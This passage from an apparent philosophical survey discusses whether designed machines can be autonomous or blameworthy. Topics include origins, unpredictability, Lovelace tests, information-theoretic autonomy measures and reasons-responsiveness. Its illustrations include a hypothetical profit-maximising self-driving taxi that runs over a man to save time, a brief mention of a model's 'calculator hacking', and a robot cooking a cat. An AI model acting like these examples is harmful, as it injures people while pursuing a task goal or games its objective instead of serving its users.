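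Gudmunsen accepts an odd consequence of restricting the condition to agents. Mele imagines that Beth gets Ann's values by passing through an electrical field, with no dean or brainwashers involved. On Gudmunsen's view, this Beth is autonomous, even though she has the same new values as the brainwashed Beth and had no more say in getting them. If the brainwashed Beth lacks autonomy because her values are not her own, it is hard to see how getting them from an electrical field instead would make them hers.

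Bringsjord holds that adding chance to a robot's program does nothing for its freedom, whereas Gudmunsen argues that values from a truly random process would not undermine a robot's autonomy, because chance is not an agent. Gudmunsen doubts that anyone could produce a coherent agent that way and recommends letting artificial agents evolve instead. He concludes that designed agents could be autonomous in principle but that no existing ones are, even those made with what engineers call evolutionary methods.

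In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues against Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, though designing them will be harder under some theories than others. Designers need only give a robot the right capacities if the hard-line reply is right, but if a soft-line reply is right, they must also do so in a way that leaves the robot's conduct sufficiently its own.

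A robot's history can matter even if the hard-line reply is right, because it affects what counts as evidence that the robot's values are its own. Beth approves of her new life when she reflects on it, but she judges it by values the brainwashers gave her. If engineers gave a robot a goal and also made it approve of that goal whenever anyone asked, its approval would not be evidence of this. We would have to find out whether a good argument could change its mind. If one could, the fact that engineers had built it would be a poor reason to deny that its values were its own.

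### A ruthless taxi

In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) defend one kind of blame that does not depend at all on an agent's origins. They imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. Late at night he sees a man lying in a narrow street. Stopping or turning round would take time, and nobody is watching, so he drives over the man. Tesber, a self-driving taxi that has learned to maximise profit, does the same for the same reasons.

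Travis is ruthless, and it is right to disapprove of him, even if a terrible childhood or evil neuroscientists made him that way. Altehenger and colleagues hold that the same is true of Tesber, whoever programmed it. Blaming a machine in this sense means judging its character badly because of what it did, which doesn't imply that it deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation. Altehenger and colleagues can therefore agree with Hakli and Mäkelä that it would be unfair to punish a robot for values others gave it.

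This is a good answer to the objection from origins, because a cruel act is still cruel after we learn why someone performed it. It is less clear that a taxi can be ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues argue that, on a leading theory, to have a desire is to have a mechanism that learns from rewards. By that theory, version D already wants fast deliveries. But version D doesn't know that ankles break, while Travis knows what it means to be run over and doesn't care. We usually call someone indifferent to a harm only if they can recognise it as a harm.

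Altehenger and colleagues also have to explain why Tesber is blameworthy and a toddler who hurts someone is not, since both lack the desire to avoid killing people. They answer that the desire's absence explains Tesber's act because Tesber could easily have had the desire, whereas a toddler could not. But they say one way Tesber could have had it is for its designers to implant it. So a machine becomes easier to blame for lacking a desire when other people can more easily rewrite its desires. It seems at least as natural to blame the designers who left the desire out.

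### A machine programmed to be Kantian

Ryan Tonkens (2009) found a related problem for engineers who want to build moral machines on Kant's theory. White's *Autonomous Reboot* presents it as a dilemma. Kant's moral agents are rational and free, and they act on a moral law that they give themselves. A machine programmed to obey that law lacks the freedom Kant's theory requires, because its rules determine everything it does. But a machine that was a Kantian agent would have to be able to act wrongly, which nobody wants from a moral machine.

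Tonkens argues that even if engineers could build a Kantian agent, Kant's own theory would forbid it. Kant held that nobody may treat a moral agent merely as a means to an end, and engineers who built one to do a job would be doing that. White disagrees, and argues that people may even have a duty to create fully autonomous machines and admit them to the moral community.

One response to the first half of the dilemma is to let the machine work out its own rules. Hew discusses a proposal by Thomas Powers for a machine that would generate principles of action and test them for consistency, much as Kant recommends. Hew objects that the machine would still need a rule for deciding which principles to accept, which a programmer would have to supply.

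This objection would also count against people, who learn many of their rules from others. A pupil learns from teachers both Pythagoras's theorem and what counts as a proof. Once she can follow the proof and would notice a mistake in it, she no longer believes the theorem just because someone told her to. Kant thought the moral law was the same for every rational being, so he could not have required each person to invent it. A machine that started with a programmer's rule against lying would be in the pupil's position if it could work out why lying is wrong and could tell when the programmer had got the rule wrong.

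## Does unpredictability show autonomy or only ignorance?

Whether a robot's behavior is surprising depends partly on what the observer knew beforehand. Nobody told version D of the warehouse robot to cut the corner by the packing station, so it may seem that the idea was its own and that it was doing more than following its makers' rules. But an engineer who had been tracking version D's delivery times and planned routes might have expected the shortcut.

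### The argument from ignorance

A critic can turn this point into an argument against some of the criteria for autonomy:

1. Whether a machine has a real capacity does not depend on what an observer knows about it.
2. By some criteria, whether a machine is autonomous does depend on what an observer knows about it.
3. So those criteria do not pick out a real capacity of the machine.

The critic suspects that people may credit the robot with a decision only because they can't see what else produced its behaviour. This would be similar to what logicians call the argument from ignorance, the mistake of believing something merely because nobody has disproved it.

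The first premise seems right. A car that can reach 120 miles an hour can do so whether or not its owner has read the manual. A magic trick isn't an exception, even though it amazes only people who don't know how it works, because explaining it changes what the audience knows and not the trick itself.

The second premise is easy to misread, because almost every judgement can change as people learn more. The argument applies only when a criterion counts the verdicts before and after people learn more as both correct. Floridi and Sanders's criterion does this when someone opens MENACE's matchboxes. A doctor who withdraws a diagnosis after seeing a blood test is instead correcting a mistake, so the change doesn't make illness a matter of what doctors know.

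This suggests a two-part test. First, we hold the machine fixed and vary what the observer knows. If the criterion then gives a different result, and neither result is mistaken, it at least partly measures the observer. Second, we hold the observer's knowledge fixed and vary the machine. Suppose engineers replace version D overnight with a robot that only plays back movements they recorded in an identical warehouse. For the first hour, the worker at the packing station notices nothing odd. A criterion based on her surprise gives the same result for both robots, although the new one would drive into her if she stepped into its path.

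### Two tests that require a puzzled observer

Around 2000, two groups of researchers proposed criteria for when a system does more than its designer put into it. Both sets of criteria explicitly include an observer's failure to understand, though neither group was offering a theory of moral agency.

One group worked on artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in simulations and robots. Researchers in the field were calling all sorts of unexpected behaviour "emergent", and in 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a standard for using the label. It has three conditions:

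- The designer builds the system by describing, in one language, how its parts interact.
- An observer who is "fully aware" of this design describes the behaviour of the whole system in another language.
- The link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

One of their examples is Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white squares. On a white square, it paints the square black and turns right. On a black square, it paints the square white and turns left. If the grid starts blank, the ant wanders messily for about ten thousand moves and then starts building a "highway", a diagonal strip that repeats forever. The highway isn't written into the rules, and it surprises even people who know them by heart.

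Requiring the observer to know the design rules out surprise that comes only from not knowing it. The worker can't call version A emergent just because she hasn't heard about the person steering it. But the verdict still depends on the observer, as Ronald and colleagues accept. Simulated birds that flock by following three steering rules were a clear case of emergence in 1987. The birds' behavior hadn't changed by 1999, but the technique was so common in computer graphics that, they write, one could say it no longer passed the test for emergence.

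Ronald and colleagues also disagree with the roboticist Luc Steels about a robot that follows walls because it is both seeking walls and avoiding obstacles. Steels called the wall-following emergent because the robot neither senses whether its distance from the wall is constant nor uses constant distance to control its movement. Ronald and colleagues don't consider it emergent, because anyone who knows about the two simpler behaviours can easily work out what they produce together. Steels's reason concerns what is in the robot, so the verdict should not depend on how clever the observer is. His is the better model if we want a criterion that describes the machine.

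Ronald and colleagues modelled their test on Turing's and think that emergence needs an observer, so they can accept the argument from ignorance without changing their view. But anyone who used their test to show that a robot's acts were its own would have to reject that argument.

The other proposal came from Selmer Bringsjord, whose robot PERI holds or drops a globe. He was unimpressed by Turing's reply to Lovelace that computers often took him by surprise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Bringsjord and his co-workers answered that computers do things we don't intend because we aren't clever or careful enough, or because the hardware fails, and that none of this amounts to originating anything. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed a stricter standard. As *Creativity and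 Machine Learning* (2021) sets it out, an artificial agent passes the Lovelace Test if and only if:

- it produces some output, such as a story;
- the output comes from processes the agent can repeat, and not from a hardware fluke;
- the designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain the output by appeal to the agent's "architecture, knowledge-base, and core functions".

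The test therefore concerns what Bringsjord and colleagues call an "epistemic relation" between the agent, its output and its human architect. Suppose an expert and a student build the same story-writing program, but the student copies it from a textbook without understanding it. The expert can explain how the program wrote its story and the student can't, so the same program passes the test when the student is its architect and fails when the expert is.

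We could fix the test by requiring that not even an ideal designer could explain the output, but then the test may be impossible to pass. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the objection that anyone with the resources to build an agent could, given enough time, explain what it did. This applies even to a learning system, because its designer could work out which data led to the output.

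Whether this objection succeeds depends on what counts as an explanation. With a complete log, an engineer could trace every multiplication that led version D to cut the corner. If that trace counts as an explanation, no ordinary computer program will ever pass. But a list of a billion multiplications would not help most people understand why the robot cut this corner and not another. If an explanation must be one a person can follow, many neural networks may pass already, and they will start to fail as researchers get better at interpreting them. Under either definition, the result does not show whether the shortcut was the robot's own.

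Bringsjord told Vice in 2014 that engineers "know exactly what to expect" from their systems, with perhaps a little surprise. He also linked passing the test to free will of a "truly autonomous" sort. AI developers can no longer say they know exactly what to expect. OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking, for example, was far too low. The error shows that forecasting is difficult, but it is not evidence that the model has free will.

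Riedl proposed a different test. A judge chooses a kind of work, such as a story, and sets conditions for it, such as that aliens abduct a boy and his girlfriend saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee vetoes tasks that would be unrealistic for an average person. The judge keeps adding conditions until the system fails, and its score depends on how many rounds it passes. A judge who had read the code would have no reason to score the story differently, so this version mostly avoids the argument from ignorance. But it measures ability rather than independence, since a machine secretly operated by a novelist would also score very well.

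### Unpredictable machines and predictable people

A tiny pseudo-random number generator starts with 7, then repeatedly multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, and takes the remainder after dividing by 16. It prints 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15. Few people who saw only these numbers would guess that 14 comes next, but anyone who knows the rule can work it out in their head. Programmers design serious generators, which use much larger numbers, to be very hard to predict from their output, yet these generators have no more autonomy than a pocket calculator.

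Something can also be hard to predict even when we fully know its laws. A double pendulum is a rod hanging from a pivot, with a second rod hanging from its end. If it swings hard enough, a tiny difference in how it starts soon leads to a completely different motion. Suppose an error in measuring the start grows tenfold every second. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would then let us predict the motion for only three more seconds. The pendulum doesn't decide where to swing, even though it is much harder to predict than version B.

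A person can be both predictable and autonomous. If Anna finds a wallet full of cash on a train, her friends are confident that she will hand it in, because they know that she thinks it is wrong to keep other people's money and that she acts on what she thinks. However much they learn about her reasons, the act is still hers. If she began keeping one wallet in ten at random, she would be less predictable and, if anything, less autonomous.

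The designer of a strong chess program can confidently predict that it will beat her, but she usually can't predict which move it will make. If she always could, she would be able to play as well as it does. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) describe a similar case, in which an imagined engineer uses simulated evolution to develop a robot that clears litter from office floors. Tests show that the robot clears 72% of the items it finds, but the engineer can't explain the strange paths it takes. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" because she expected the robot to work but can't understand how it does.

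The claim that a robot is unpredictable is incomplete, much like the claim that it is independent. We have to say what about the robot nobody can predict, and how precisely. *Setting the Demons Loose*, a paper on the philosophy of computing, argues that prediction comes in degrees, so a system can be unpredictable by the strictest standard without being unpredictable in general. The paper uses this point to reject some theories of emergence, but the point also helps with autonomy. We may have no idea which way a double pendulum will be swinging in a minute and still be sure that friction will eventually leave it hanging straight down.

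The pendulum shows that surprising steps towards a predictable result are not enough for autonomy either. The chess program differs from the pendulum because it can win in many ways. If its opponent changes plan, it changes its moves and usually still wins. This ability is a fact about the program that someone with the code could check.

### Four sources of surprise

A machine can surprise us for at least four reasons, and more knowledge would not remove them all.

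| Source of surprise | Example | Would more knowledge remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown code | The worker has never seen version B's rules | Yes, if she could read and follow them |
| Unknown inputs | An engineer knows the rules but not that a box has fallen in the aisle | Yes, though she might have to know everything that will happen in the warehouse |
| Chance | A robot chooses its route by the decay of a radioactive atom | No, if the chance is real, because there is nothing more to know than the odds |
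| Computation with no shortcut | To find out where a program will end up, we have to go through every step | Only if we run the program or a copy of it |

Version D combines several of these. Its maker may not understand its weights, which count here as part of its code, and doesn't know what the robot met in the customer's building. The robot also tries out routes at random, but it probably uses a pseudo-random generator. Someone who knew the generator's starting number could predict those choices, so they only seem random to people who don't know the code and inputs. From neural networks onwards, most of the loss of control that Matthias describes comes from programmers not knowing the code or the inputs.

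Stephen Wolfram calls the fourth source "computational irreducibility". Wolfram Science points out that even with an adequate model of a thing, working out the consequences may be irreducibly difficult. Scientists used to assume that once they had such a model, they could immediately learn whatever they wanted to know about the thing.

Whether a computation has a shortcut doesn't depend on whether anyone has found it, though the two are easy to confuse. During the messy part of Langton's ant's path, people find out where it will go by running the rules. Once it starts building its highway, it repeats the same 104 moves, as it did before anyone noticed the pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can use a little division to calculate where the ant will be after a million more moves.

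"Unpredictable in principle" can therefore mean at least two things. It may mean that the present doesn't determine what will happen, as with real chance, or that it does, but no method gives the answer with less work than running the system. A machine of the second kind can still be predicted by running a copy of it. An engineer could copy version D's weights and its generator's starting number, feed the copy the sensor readings she expects, and run it on a faster computer. If she predicted the readings correctly, she would know whether the robot was going to cut the corner before it reached the packing station.

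We can't say when a radioactive atom will decay, but we know the odds exactly. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses "Knightian freedom", a stronger kind of physical unpredictability in which not even the odds are available. He doesn't offer it as a full account of free will, and he thinks the more metaphysical parts of that subject may lie outside science.

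The argument from ignorance does not apply to real chance, Knightian freedom or computation that really has no shortcut, because these are features of the world that remain however much an observer learns. A definition of autonomy as unpredictability of these kinds would pass the test from the start of this section, but it would count the wrong things as autonomous. Bringsjord said that random numbers would not let PERI choose whether to drop the globe, and a device with no knowable odds would not let it choose either.

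Sometimes a computation has no shortcut, so nobody can find out what a machine will do except by running it. This kind of unpredictability looks like a more promising sign of autonomy because it comes from the machine's own workings, but it doesn't make the results the machine's own in any sense that matters for blame. Simple rules can generate patterns with no known shortcut, and some of the programs that do so are only a few lines long and have no goals, let alone reasons. The lack of a shortcut does show that people can write a program without knowing everything it will do, and that in a sense they could not have decided its acts in advance.

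### Three replies

Defenders of unpredictability can say that they offer it only as evidence of autonomy, as smoke is evidence of fire, and that evidence always depends on what people know. This reply avoids the argument from ignorance entirely. It suits the Lovelace Test quite well, since Bringsjord and colleagues wanted a better way to detect minds and did not say that having a mind consists in baffling one's designer.

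Surprising behaviour is weak evidence that a machine is autonomous. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a certain machine is autonomous, and that 90% of autonomous machines and 80% of other machines surprise their designers. When this one surprises its designer, the chance that it is autonomous rises from 10% to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.72), or about 11%. If only 10% of the other machines were surprising, it would rise to 50%. These numbers are made up, but even very ordinary machines do unexpected things. Ronald and colleagues observe that when a bank's accounting program behaves unexpectedly, the programmer prepares to work late. Yet when a society of simulated creatures does something surprising, researchers may record it as emergent behaviour.

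Some surprises are better evidence than others. If a robot gets round a blocked aisle by a route nobody had thought of, its success gives us some reason to think it can look for routes. We would have the same reason if its designer had expected that route.

Another reply, which extends Sullins's point that upbringing programs people too, is that people also look mechanical when described in enough detail. Wolfram Science proposes that each step in human thought probably follows definite rules, and that thought seems free of obvious laws because the results of those rules are so hard to compute in advance. If learning how a robot works shows that it isn't autonomous, then learning how brains work would show that people aren't either.

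This is right, and it is a good answer to people who think that seeing the mechanism always removes the autonomy. But the argument from ignorance doesn't depend on that view, only on the claim that a real capacity would still be there after we had seen the mechanism. If neuroscientists one day described every cell in Anna's brain, she would still be able to listen to an argument about the wallet and change her mind if it was a good one, and the scientists would be able to see how she did it. The comparison with people therefore supports the test. It gives us a reason to look for something in robots that would still be there after a full description, as Anna's ability would, and not to settle for the fact that we lack such a description.

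Defenders can also say that practical judgements have to rest on what people can know. The worker at the packing station can't read version D's weights, so she has to treat the robot as something that might do anything, and so does a manager deciding where to put the benches. This is true, but it concerns how people should act around the robot, not whether it is autonomous. It is sensible to treat an unlabelled bottle in a laboratory as poison even though it might contain water.

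Unpredictability is also a reason for people to take more care, as Grodzinsky and colleagues argue about designers. Ronald and Sipper apply this to testing, noting that engineers can trust a conventional product partly because they have a well-understood theory of how it works. They have no such theory for an evolved robot or a neural network, so the company should review its testing much more strictly before launch.

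### Direct control and adaptability under the test

Sullins's criterion, that no other agent is directly controlling the robot, passes both halves of the test. If someone tells the worker that a person is steering version A from the control room, she will stop calling the robot autonomous and say she had been wrong. She had been wrong by Sullins's criterion too, because the robot was under direct control the whole time. If instead nobody tells her anything and the radio link fails, her knowledge stays the same, but the right answer changes because nobody is steering the robot any more.

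Passing the test shows that direct control is a real fact about the situation. But freedom from direct control is not a capacity, since a telerobot can't do anything new when its operator loses the signal.

Floridi and Sanders's adaptability condition fails both halves. By their theory, the worker who finds that version D's rules change and the engineer who finds that they don't are both right about the same robot at the same time. If we secretly replaced version D with version A, the worker would still be right, at her level, to call the machine adaptive, even though the person with the joystick would be doing all the learning.

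We can fix the condition by removing the observer from it and calling a machine adaptive if what happens to it changes how it would later respond to the same situation. To test this, an engineer could save version D's network in its first week and again in its twentieth, give both copies identical sensor readings from the packing station, and compare how closely each would pass. The result would not depend on how well anyone understood the network's weights. The copies from version A would show no difference, since its operator's experience isn't stored in the robot.

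Version D is adaptable in this sense, but this is a very modest feature. MENACE has it whether its boxes are open or shut, and so does a leather boot that has softened to the shape of its owner's foot.

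## Autonomy as a capacity of the machine itself

A capacity that could be relevant to blame must require more than the adaptability of a leather boot but, like that adaptability, must still be present after engineers have fully described the machine. Philosophers and scientists have proposed at least three such capacities: control over one's own behaviour, dependence on one's own past, and acting for reasons.

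### Control over one's own behaviour

Wheeler's *Autonomy* starts from the idea that an autonomous thing governs itself. In a machine, he says, governing means controlling, as a Watt governor controls the speed of a steam engine. The engine spins two weights, which swing outwards as it speeds up and partly close the steam valve. On this account, a machine lacks autonomy to the extent that outside causes control what it does.

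A machine can control its behaviour without controlling every force that acts on it. Wheeler takes this point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A footballer can't control the wind, but a skilled one can allow for it, or even use it, to score from a free kick. So boxes and wet floors can affect version D's route without the warehouse controlling the machine.

We can find out what controls a machine by interfering with it. Suppose someone pushes version B off its line as it drives to a loading bay, and it returns to the line. We can look for what keeps it on course by disconnecting things one at a time. Version A, the telerobot, would stop correcting its course if we cut its radio link, because the operator was making the corrections. Version B has no such link, and would stop correcting its course only if we disconnected its own computer. An object's surroundings can also control its path.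 A parcel on a chute reaches the bottom every time, but if we remove one side of the chute, the parcel falls off and doesn't return.

Interfering also shows where a machine's control ends. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. As Wheeler describes the preliminary findings, the software detected her six seconds before impact and classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. About a second before impact it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but it had no emergency braking system to use because the engineers had feared that false alarms would make the car behave erratically. The car was steering itself, but it did not control whether it stopped in an emergency.

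One difficulty is that the Watt governor also passes this kind of test. When a heavier load slows the engine, the governor opens the valve and restores the speed by its own mechanism. Wheeler can answer that autonomy comes in degrees. He borrows three scales from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and a governor would score near zero on all of them.

One of Boden's scales measures how far a machine's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour. Two copies of version C, the frozen network, will respond to the same situation in the same way, whereas two copies of version D would come to behave differently after a few months in different warehouses. Boden counts such individuality towards autonomy. Another scale measures how far the mechanisms organise themselves, as when simulated birds form a flock without a leader. Wheeler points out that some chemical reactions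 also organise themselves, so self-organisation alone is not enough for autonomy. Boden's remaining scale measures how far the machine can examine its own mechanisms and selectively change them, as Anna did when she trained herself to stop interrupting people. Version D does well only on the scale for experience.

Wheeler thinks that an agent could score high on all three and still not be fully autonomous, because a fully autonomous agent could also form a plan for its life and revise it in light of evidence. It would have to take on new values as well as new beliefs. He suggests that this may be less remote than it sounds, since some researchers think the brain does it by Bayesian inference, a method of updating probabilities that AI systems already use. But evidence that a floor is slippery can raise a machine's estimate of the chance of a fall without giving it any reason to care whether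 someone falls. A machine would need some initial values before evidence could lead it to new ones.

### Dependence on one's own past

Some researchers have tried to measure self-determination with statistics. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: An information theoretic perspective*, proposed measuring how much a system's present state reveals about its next state when we already know the state of its surroundings. In its simplest form, their measure is

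A = I(S_next; S_now | E_now) = H(S_next | E_now) − H(S_next | S_now, E_now)

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of its surroundings, and H is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in tossing a fair coin. The formula takes the uncertainty about the system's next state given only the surroundings, and subtracts the uncertainty that remains given the system's own state too. The result depends on how probable the states are, not on whether anybody knows them.

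Suppose a machine has two possible states, 0 and 1, and so do its surroundings. The two states are equally likely for each, and the machine's present state is independent of its surroundings. The table shows how four such machines score.

| How the machine reaches its next state | Uncertainty given the surroundings | Uncertainty given its own state too | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It copies its surroundings | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
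| It flips a fair coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| It reverses its own last state | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| It reverses its state if the surroundings are 1, and otherwise keeps it | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The copying machine scores 0 because its surroundings determine everything it does. The coin-flipping machine is the most unpredictable of the four, but it also scores 0, because its present state doesn't influence its next one. Unlike unpredictability alone, the measure therefore distinguishes self-determination from randomness.

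But the machine that reverses its last state gets the highest score possible for a two-state machine, even though it only alternates, like a flashing indicator on a car. This is a serious objection to treating the score as a measure of anything that matters morally. A high score can show that a machine's past affects what it does next, but not that the machine does anything worthwhile as a result.

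The last machine in the table works like a bedside lamp with a push button. The lamp changes only when someone presses the button, yet it also scores one bit, because we can't tell what a press will do unless we know whether the lamp is on. Bertschinger and colleagues call such interactions "synergetic" and concede that we can't attribute the result to the system or the surroundings alone. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (2022) distinguishes between information that comes only from the system's state and information available only when that state is combined with the surroundings. On that analysis, the alternating machine's bit comes entirely from its own state, while the lamp's comes entirely from the combination.

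The score also depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. For example, a very simple telerobot might copy its operator's last joystick movement while the operator alternates between left and right. If we leave the joystick out of the surroundings, the robot seems to reverse its own last move each time and scores a full bit, but it scores 0 if we include the joystick, because it is only copying.

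A system's boundary is not always as easy to find as a robot's casing. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues had already questioned where it lies in a 2006 version of the work, where they tried the measure on gliders in the Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid although no cell moves. Before we can measure a glider's autonomy, we have to decide whether the system is the moving pattern or a fixed patch of cells.

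We have to know how a system and its surroundings influence each other before we can choose the right formula. Suppose the alternating machine has a light that shows its present state, and we count the light as part of the surroundings. The surroundings then reveal the machine's state, so its score falls from 1 bit to 0, though it works exactly as before. Bertschinger and colleagues advise leaving the surroundings out of the formula when the system fully controls them.

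If the system and its surroundings influence each other, watching them may not show which one produced the pattern, but intervening can. For example, an engineer could turn the simple telerobot to the left by hand when it would have been facing right. If its next move is the same as it would have been without the turn, the robot's own state was not producing the alternation. Bertschinger and colleagues define a "causal" version of their measure for cases in which we know how the parts interact.

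The choice between watching and interfering made a large difference in an experiment reported in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021). The experiment used 150 simulated creatures whose tiny neural networks had evolved to follow a path, with symbols showing where to turn left or right. The symbols' meanings were fixed for 50 creatures and changed from trial to trial for the other 100, so those creatures benefited from working them out and remembering them. Albantakis compared the 97 creatures that completed every path.

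When Albantakis used only the creatures' recorded activity, those with fixed symbols scored about 0 and the others about 1 bit. The extra bit was probably the remembered meaning of a symbol. Scores varied little among creatures that had faced the same task. They depended on the task as well as the creature, so they did not measure a capacity of the creature alone. Albantakis then calculated what each network would do from every possible state, including states it never reached on the path. By this causal measure, creatures that had solved the same task got quite different scores, so two machines can behave alike and differ widely in autonomy.

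Memory raises a further problem. Bertschinger (2009), summarizing the research, reported a close relationship between measured autonomy and memory. But a creature's memory of a symbol came from its surroundings, and if the measure took account of a long enough history of those surroundings, the bit of measured autonomy might disappear. Albantakis warns that the measure might eventually pick up only random noise inside the system. Version D would have the same problem, because it learned about the corner by driving around the warehouse. A measure that took account of the warehouse's full history would count little of that knowledge toward its autonomy, whereas on Boden's scale the same learning makes it more autonomous. Boden's view seems better here, since having learned arithmetic at school doesn't make Anna less autonomous when she uses it.

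The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed a measure that uses errors of prediction. It adapts a method by the economist Clive Granger for asking whether one series of data helps to predict another. By the measure in Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, a system is autonomous if its own past helps to predict its future better than the past of its surroundings does alone. He tried it on a simulation of predators and prey, in which evolutionary adaptation could raise the score. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) names the measure G-autonomy. In the usual form of Granger's method, the score is

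G = ln(variance of errors without the system's own past / variance of errors with it)

Suppose we predict version D's speed from the people and boxes around it, and our errors have a variance of 0.09. If adding its earlier speeds reduces this to 0.03, the score is ln(0.09/0.03), or about 1.10. If its earlier speeds don't help, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) later proposed a reformulation of the score as part of a method for handling groups of variables together.

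A trolley rolling freely across the floor would also score well, because a heavy object's speed at one moment predicts its speed at the next very well. This is the same problem as with the flashing indicator, and changing the statistics won't remove it. Barnett, Barrett and Seth showed in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that Granger's method and a standard information-based measure of influence are equivalent for normally distributed data.

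### Acting for reasons

Neither the trolley nor the flashing indicator has a reason for what it does. According to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person must have "guidance control" over an act to be morally responsible for it. Battaglia (2026) explains in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* that the mechanism that leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation, must be moderately responsive to reasons and must be the agent's own.

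The word "moderately" matters because people often ignore good reasons and are still responsible. Suppose Anna drives a forklift round a corner too fast because she wants to go home. She would have slowed down if she had seen a child in the aisle or heard that her brakes were failing. She can recognise reasons and act on them, though she ignored a good one today. If she had been having a seizure, she could not have responded to any reason to slow down.

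Ownership is about the agent's relation to the mechanism. As Battaglia describes it, the agent must understand how her actions come about and accept responsibility for them, which takes some self-reflection. Anna does this if she admits that she rushes when tired and agrees that her colleagues may fairly complain about it.

We can test for responsiveness by changing one reason at a time. An engineer could place a person, a shop-window dummy and a stack of boxes beside the packing station, matched so that version D's sensors detect no difference between them except the person's signs of life. If the robot passes all three at the same distance, the person's ability to feel pain makes no difference to its behavior. If it gives the person more room, we still have to find out why. It might keep its distance from anything warm, in which case it would give a heater just as much room.

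Wheeler repeats a story, possibly untrue, about a network that seemed to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones but had learned to distinguish cloudy skies from clear ones. He also describes a real experiment in which researchers altered pictures of cars too slightly for people to notice, and a network stopped classifying them as cars. A machine like that might respond to a reason in every ordinary test and miss it when a few pixels changed. People make odd mistakes too, so one failure wouldn't show that the machine can't respond to reasons, but a pattern of failures that made no sense as responses to reasons would be strong evidence that it can't.

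Battaglia denies that autonomous systems, however advanced, can properly meet either of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions. She draws on the philosophers Robert Brandom and Stephen Darwall, who treat giving reasons as something people do with one another. A person who makes a claim commits herself to defending it and recognises other people's right to challenge her. In Battaglia's view, machines turn inputs into outputs without making any such commitment.

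This seems right about version D, since nobody can even ask it questions, but it is less convincing as a claim about every possible machine. A language model can already give a reason for its answer and withdraw the answer when someone shows that the reason was bad. Battaglia would call this simulated, and it may be. To find out, we would have to check whether the reason the model gave affected what it did next, and her argument doesn't show that every machine must fail that check. She also says that an autonomous agent must be recognised by others in return. That would make autonomy depend partly on observers again, yet a slave whose owners never listen to him can still understand reasons and act on them.

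Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, also base autonomy on reasons but don't require the machine to have feelings or a place in a community. They distinguish autonomy from independence. A household robot that cooks its owner's cat for dinner may be independent, but they think it isn't autonomous. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Behaviour is an autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
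2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. So an autonomous action can't be unethical.

Hooker and Kim accept that every action has a physical cause. A hiccup can be explained only by its physical cause, whereas holding one's breath to stop the hiccups can also be explained by a reason. They apply the same distinction to robots. The output of a neural network causes a robot's behaviour but isn't a reason for it, so an autonomous robot would also have to produce reasons and check them.

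One test is whether an action would still achieve the agent's purpose if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Hooker and Kim imagine a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren to save time when the patient's condition isn't urgent. If all ambulances did this, other drivers would start to ignore sirens, and the siren would no longer save time. The ambulance can't pass the test by adopting a narrower rule, such as using the siren only on a particular street between 9 and 10 in the morning, because its real reason would still be to save time.

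Version D's shortcut would pass this check, because such shortcuts would still save time if every warehouse robot took them. To condemn it, Hooker and Kim would need their separate principle that an agent may not interfere with other agents' plans, such as the worker's plan to walk to her bench. They argue that anyone who interferes must, to be consistent, accept the same interference with his own plans, and so decides both to carry them out and not to. This is the most doubtful part of their case. A ruthless man might think that the strong may push the weak aside, even when he is the weaker one. He is wrong, but he doesn't seem to be contradicting himself.

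Their conclusion also makes blame harder to explain. If nobody can do wrong autonomously, a fraudster who spent years planning his crime didn't commit it autonomously. Hooker and Kim could reply that he is to blame because he could have acted autonomously and didn't. That would be a reasonable answer, but a machine with the same capacity could also fail to use it, so making a machine capable of autonomy would not guarantee that it behaved ethically.

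List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, avoids this difficulty by asking what an agent is able to do. He gives three conditions for holding something responsible. It must be able to judge what is right or wrong and respond appropriately, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and have the control needed to choose between its options. An animal can pursue goals without meeting the first condition. List sees no reason in principle why an electronic system couldn't meet all three, though he doesn't claim any existing one does.

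List also holds that an agent must really have internal states that represent how things are and others that set its goals, and that these must lead it to act. Dennett thinks a system has beliefs and goals if we can predict it well by treating it as having them, whereas List takes successful prediction only as evidence that it does.

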